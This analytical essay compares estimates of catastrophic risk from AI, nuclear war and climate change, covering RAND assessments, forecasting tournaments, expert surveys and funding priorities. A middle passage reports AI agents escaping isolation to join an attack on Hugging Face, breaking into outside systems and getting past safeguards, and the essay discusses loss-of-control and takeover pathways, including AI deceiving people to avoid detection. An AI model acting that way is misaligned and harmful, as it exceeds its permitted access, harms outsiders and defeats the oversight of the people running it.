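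Supporters of an entry sometimes make their case harder to make by starting with the worst outcome. Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the January debate by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Hansard, 2026). The debate took its title from a more careful warning by Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5. He said in October 2025 that autonomous AI systems might one day evade human control, but that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios".

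Loss of control can also happen on a smaller scale. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, grades it by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Officials could choose a scenario from the middle of the range, such as AI agents that take over a cloud company's computers and keep spreading for several weeks while hospitals and banks lose access to their data. A scenario of that size, unlike human extinction, would fit the register well because it would be a discrete event that needed an emergency response, which is the government's definition of an acute risk.

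Listing AI beside nuclear war and climate change might not help much if officials kept planning for one emergency at a time. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) criticised plans that cover a single emergency, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, but not several that trigger one another. An AI incident could easily involve such a chain of emergencies.

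### The American law and the RAND assessment

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 with support from both parties. The Act uses "existential risk" only for human extinction. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the head of the federal emergency agency, to send Congress a risk assessment within a year and another every ten years. Each assessment must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. Congress named pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change as examples of catastrophic risks. It referred to "emerging technologies" but did not name AI.

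The department asked RAND to do the work and to focus on six dangers, including AI. It published the result in late October 2024, about ten months after the deadline, according to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes each danger by its most significant consequences, its likelihood and the quality of the evidence.

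| | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Amplifies nuclear war, pandemics and climate change; could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or disempower humanity | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths and billions of indirect ones; ecological damage could cause extinction | Deaths, disruption and damaged ecosystems, followed by slower economic growth |
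| Likelihood | "Deeply uncertain"; depends on human decisions, among other things | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Warming of 2°C is likely; warming above 4°C has a chance under 1% |
| Evidence | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Direct effects well understood; indirect effects less predictable | Good near-term temperature forecasts; more doubt about later decades and tipping points |

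Nuclear war has the strongest claim to be ranked the most severe, because it is the only one of the three given a death toll. AI might be as harmful, but Willis and colleagues had no models to estimate the harm. Climate change has the best evidence, and some of it is reassuring. The researchers judged that 2°C of warming would be catastrophic for some regions but not for the whole world.

They also explained why they did not focus on probabilities, and their table shows why a ranking by probability would mislead, because its figures are not comparable. Researchers can use craters and telescope observations to estimate that an asteroid impact with global effects happens about once in ten million years. The range for nuclear war is so wide that it could rank first or last, depending on which estimate is used. The table has no figure for AI. The climate figure is the chance of a level of warming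 that could have catastrophic results but might not, rather than the chance of a global catastrophe. Human decisions can also quickly change the odds of nuclear war or an AI disaster.

Congress had required separate estimates for each threat only "where reasonably feasible and credible". Willis and colleagues charted the dangers instead of ranking them, using how far the damage would spread and how good the evidence was. They advised governments to plan for a danger once the evidence was adequate, and to fund research where it was not. For nuclear war they listed bomb shelters, food stocks and arrangements to keep a government running. They wrote "not applicable" under response and recovery for AI, because they did not know what form the disaster would take. Their suggestions for AI were measures to take before a disaster, including human oversight of high-risk decisions and a pause in development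 until safety protocols existed.

The Act does not call for another assessment until December 2033. The nearest federal document since the last one is the intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026, which has a different purpose. The agencies put transnational organised crime first among threats to the American homeland and warned that other states were modernising their nuclear weapons, according to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation* (2026). They treated AI mainly as an element of national power in the contest with China, according to Kozlowskyj's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026). An agency can rank AI high for that reason without believing that AI could end civilisation.

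### What has changed since 2024

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Lathrop and Moon had also worked on the 2024 assessment. The report examines whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the planet, but does not estimate how likely that is.

Vermeer wrote in *Scientific American* that even if an AI system controlled all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The 2024 assessment and the Lancet Commission were less hopeful. Vermeer's team could not rule out extinction by disease, but a germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, who would also have to die for humanity to go extinct. The team thought that manufacturing huge quantities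 of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable, though a chemical industry of that size would be hard to hide.

The researchers concluded that in every case, an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, access to key physical systems through computers, the ability to survive without human maintenance, and the ability to persuade or deceive people to avoid detection. Most of the routes would also take long enough for people to notice and respond. These findings make extinction look very difficult, but they are much less informative about smaller catastrophes, because a disease could kill a tenth of humanity without any of the follow-up that the researchers considered so demanding.

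The evaluator METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models entered real outside systems because a misconfigured test had connected them to the internet. The company concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

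These incidents weaken the 2024 finding that little empirical evidence exists. They show that present systems can get past safeguards, work together in large numbers and harm outsiders without being told to attack them. They bear mostly on two of the four requirements in the 2025 study, access to computer systems and avoiding detection. None of the agents is known to have aimed to kill anyone, and all of them depended on data centres that people run and can switch off. METR thought the main aim at Hugging Face was to learn how the test was scored. The incidents are therefore good evidence that smaller losses of control can happen, but weak evidence about the likelihood of a global catastrophe.

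### China and the United Nations

The Chinese government treats AI as a matter for emergency planning, though it has not published a ranking of AI against nuclear war or climate change. Its national emergency response plan, revised in early 2025, mentions AI risks alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, as Brian Tse of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI pointed out in *Time* that August. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for systems of early warning and emergency response for AI. That September a standards committee under China's internet regulator issued the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and the danger that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Chinese scientists Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University went further in March 2024. They joined Hinton, Bengio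 and other Western colleagues in Beijing in a statement that compared the cooperation AI needs with the cooperation that helped to avert nuclear war. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In June 2023, within two weeks of the CAIS statement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that experts had declared AI a threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", a stronger claim than the one they had signed. He favoured an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. His advisory body on AI did not recommend such an agency in its final report of September 2024, although it thought a stronger institution might become necessary if the risks grew. Governments chose something closer to the panel that reviews climate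 science. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI to summarise the evidence every year without prescribing policy. It appointed the members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel's remit excludes military uses of AI, so it cannot assess the use of AI in nuclear command, which is the link between AI and nuclear weapons that most worries the board of the Doomsday Clock.

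## Forecasts that compare AI with nuclear war and climate change in numbers

RAND's researchers gave no figure for the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, but other people have given figures since 2008. Most of them rate AI as more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction. They give climate change a low probability or leave it out.

### Two early rankings

In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked people at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks to guess the chances of various disasters before 2100. They reported the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

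| Before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Respondents to Sandberg and Bostrom's survey rated nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a million or a billion people, but AI more likely to cause extinction. Their median estimate for AI was 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction, so they apparently assumed that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would kill everyone else too. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution. They had dropped blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and everyone they surveyed had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe. The survey did not list climate change, though several respondents wrote in climate disasters. The median estimate for extinction caused by weapons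 based on molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, was also 5%, and few people would now consider that danger as serious as AI.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He explained the AI figure in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He multiplied a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future. He based the 20% mainly on an analogy. Humans control what happens to orangutans because humans have greater cognitive abilities, so a more capable system could control what happens to humans. The analogy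 makes the danger believable, but it gives no particular reason to choose 20% over 2%.

Ord's nuclear figure is low because he knew of no scientifically established way for a war fought with current arsenals to cause extinction or permanent collapse. He thought humanity would probably recover from a nuclear war, so the low figure does not mean he thought one was unlikely.

Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, argues that even this range is too narrow, and that Ord never makes clear whether his AI figure includes deliberate misuse. However, if his AI estimate were three times too high and his nuclear war estimate three times too low, AI would still be about ten times as large a risk, at 1 in 30 compared with 1 in 333.

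In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord discussed how the risks had changed but gave no new numbers. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst projections and scientists had narrowed the range of warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the approaching end of New START. He was unsure whether AI risk had risen or fallen, since governments had begun to pay attention but companies were racing one another. By November 2025 he thought that the case for AI risk was less speculative than when he wrote *The Precipice*, and that AI posed the most risk of any danger this decade (podcast episode *Toby Ord - Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, 2025). In July 2026 he told Wiblin that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, and he argued for a moratorium on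 superintelligence.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Lancet Commission took its probabilities for AI from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons or disease, and others studied existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

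The organisers could not pay people for being right about 2100, so for questions that ran past 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring". Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher the closer they came. They could also win prizes for well-argued explanations. Those who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cautions that superforecasters scored higher because they predicted one another well, and that they are a small group who talk to each other a lot.

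The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, now over 800 million people. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. They counted deaths from a nuclear winter as deaths from nuclear weapons. The medians for AI come from Hadshar and those for nuclear weapons from the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk |
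|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Superforecasters gave engineered disease a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. The organisers asked about this in a separate survey afterwards because their funders worried that discussing it might spread dangerous information.

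Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure implies that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with only about 2% of nuclear ones. This is rough, since medians from separate questions do not have to be consistent. Forecasters pointed out that a nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that nobody would target remote Pacific islands. Some argued similarly that AI would have little reason to hunt down isolated people. Others feared that an AI system might use up the resources people need or make the planet uninhabitable, in which case living on an island would not help.

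Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and AI a 0.01% chance. In their forecasts to 2100, this fifty-fold difference shrinks to less than twofold.

AI ranks first on both measures in the specialists' column, but about 30 AI specialists judged AI and a separate panel of 13 nuclear specialists judged nuclear weapons. People may choose a field because they already think it dangerous. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which is much concerned with AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the full report, as quoted in a reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

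The tournament's organisers asked about temperatures, renewable energy and carbon capture, but not about the chance that climate change would kill a tenth of humanity, so the forecasts don't allow a direct comparison with AI. The superforecasters' figures for AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural disasters add up to about 8%, and their figure for a catastrophe from any cause was 9%. That would leave only about one percentage point for climate change and all other causes, though again the medians do not have to add up.

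After four months of argument had changed few minds, the institute brought together 22 people for a closer look at AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The participants spent much of the project looking for events by 2030 that would settle the dispute, with little success. The worried group put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, and the most useful question they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of that gap. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about timing, since over the next thousand years the worried group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30% for a set of very bad outcomes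 that included extinction.

### What the short-range forecasts got wrong

By mid-2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. On four tests of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The forecasts had closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

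This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' long-range figures for AI. In a survey after the tournament, their median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. That is still below the specialists' 3%.

This is a weaker reason to trust the specialists. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their views on long-term risk. Both groups also expected too much of climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A forecaster who corrected for both errors would worry more about AI, and perhaps a little more about climate change.

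### Surveys of AI researchers

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In another version of the question, which specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10%, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. The survey did not include matching questions about nuclear war or climate change. AI has progressed rapidly in the three years since, so the results are best read as a record of what researchers thought in 2023.

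A newer survey also leaves the comparison open, because all 24 risks it covers come from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports this study of 272 experts by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) summarises the forecasts: if development carries on as usual, the experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 risks. But the study counts either a loss of more than $100 billion or the death of more than a million people as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina would have met the financial threshold. The percentages are therefore not comparable with the tournament's, where a catastrophe means 800 million deaths.

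### Do these probabilities mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should ignore such numbers. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nothing adequately supports an estimate. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because there have been millions of them, but AI has never caused an extinction or anything close to one. Astronomers can use physics to estimate the danger from asteroids, but no comparable theory covers AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor would give weight if forecasters had shown skill at this sort of question. They argue that forecasters cannot demonstrate such skill when the event is unique or extremely rare.

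Many of these objections also apply to estimates of nuclear war. No nuclear catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, had happened in the 77 years between Hiroshima and the forecasts. Some participants applied the "rule of three", a statistical rule for events that have never occurred. After *n* years without one, the yearly chance is probably below 3/*n*, here 3/77 or 3.9%. At that upper limit, the chance of at least one nuclear catastrophe between 2022 and 2100 would be 1 − 0.961^78, or about 95%, so the historical record alone rules out very little. Other participants counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki, or tried to work out how close the Cold War's near misses had come, and one team noted that the choice of starting point could change the answer tenfold or more. RAND's range for nuclear war, from negligible to above 80%, is as wide as one would expect from such evidence.

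Forecasters' skill is hard to test for both dangers as well. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters and none of them happens. The chance of that is 37% if the 1% estimate is right and 90% if the true figure is 0.1%. The result would do little to show which figure was right, and nobody has 100 comparable chances of human extinction to check.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they argue that AI risk is harder to forecast. Physicists know what a warhead does to a city, and governments can count warheads, although scientists still argue about nuclear winter. For AI, forecasters have to guess both what the systems will be able to do and what they will do with those abilities. The tournament's results partly support this. Specialists' median estimate was twice the superforecasters' for a nuclear catastrophe, but almost six times theirs for an AI catastrophe.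 For extinction, it was between seven and eight times theirs in both cases, so there is hardly more reason to trust the nuclear extinction figure than the AI one.

The numbers also appear to depend on how the question is asked. The same reader discussion of the tournament describes a test in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff, who expected it to be smaller among people used to working with probabilities but had not tested this.

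Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledged before the tournament, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), that such contests are a poor fit for a subject in which feedback comes so slowly. Karger has since said that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. He defends the forecasts on the grounds that politicians who hold hearings on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, and that a written number at least lets others see and dispute that assumption. He compares the forecasts with surveys of expected inflation. The comparison is too favourable, because economists find out within a year or two who was right about inflation. Still, a minister who refuses to use any number has to decide how much to spend, and that decision implies an estimate of the risk.

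Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having whether the risk is high or negligible, such as better cybersecurity. Their approach gives less guidance on an expensive measure such as a moratorium, which makes sense only if the danger is fairly large.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which spreads slowly through the economy and does harm through particular uses. It argues that limiting who has AI, as governments do with nuclear weapons, would be hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread, and it proposes putting defences where the harm happens, for example in hospitals' computer systems. Ord agrees in part. He thinks nuclear technology as a whole, including power stations, is a better parallel than the bomb. But he also points out that people had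 lived with nuclear weapons for 38 years before scientists proposed nuclear winter as a way they might end civilisation, and that those who had worried earlier were not foolish. On enforcement, he notes that even if the knowledge is widespread, only a handful of companies make the equipment needed to produce advanced chips.

### How effective altruists turn numbers into priorities

Effective altruists try to find out where extra money or work would do the most good, and many of them have concluded that it is in reducing the risk from AI. They usually compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem, neglectedness is how few resources it already receives, and tractability is how far more resources would help. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, has defined them so that they multiply:

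good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The last term is large when spending is small, so AI can rank first despite a lower probability. The example uses the superforecasters' figures for catastrophe, with AI rounded to 2%, and assumes that the two disasters would do equal harm. The spending figures and the effect of doubling them are invented.

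| | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 2% |
| Present spending on prevention | $400 million | $100 million |
| Share of the risk removed by doubling it | One tenth | One tenth |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | 0.4 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
| Fall per extra $100 million | 0.1 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |

Nuclear war is twice as likely, but spending the next $100 million on AI does twice as much good. The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned in a similar way. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. In the survey after the tournament, the organisers also asked both groups to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything, and superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second.

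A change in funding can change priorities even when the risks stay the same. The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, according to Ord, and then it withdrew. Each dollar still in the field should now have more effect.

The main objection is that nobody knows how tractable AI risk is. If doubling the spending on AI removed a fortieth of the risk instead of a tenth, AI's figure in the last line of the table would be 0.05 percentage points and nuclear war would come first. Researchers have begun to estimate tractability for nuclear war. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports estimates from 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters of how particular policies would affect the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. Ord, who ranks AI first, said in 2025 that people like him were offering the public few good options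 for acting on AI risk. Some work on AI could even increase the danger, for example by helping companies build stronger systems sooner, which would make the tractability term negative.
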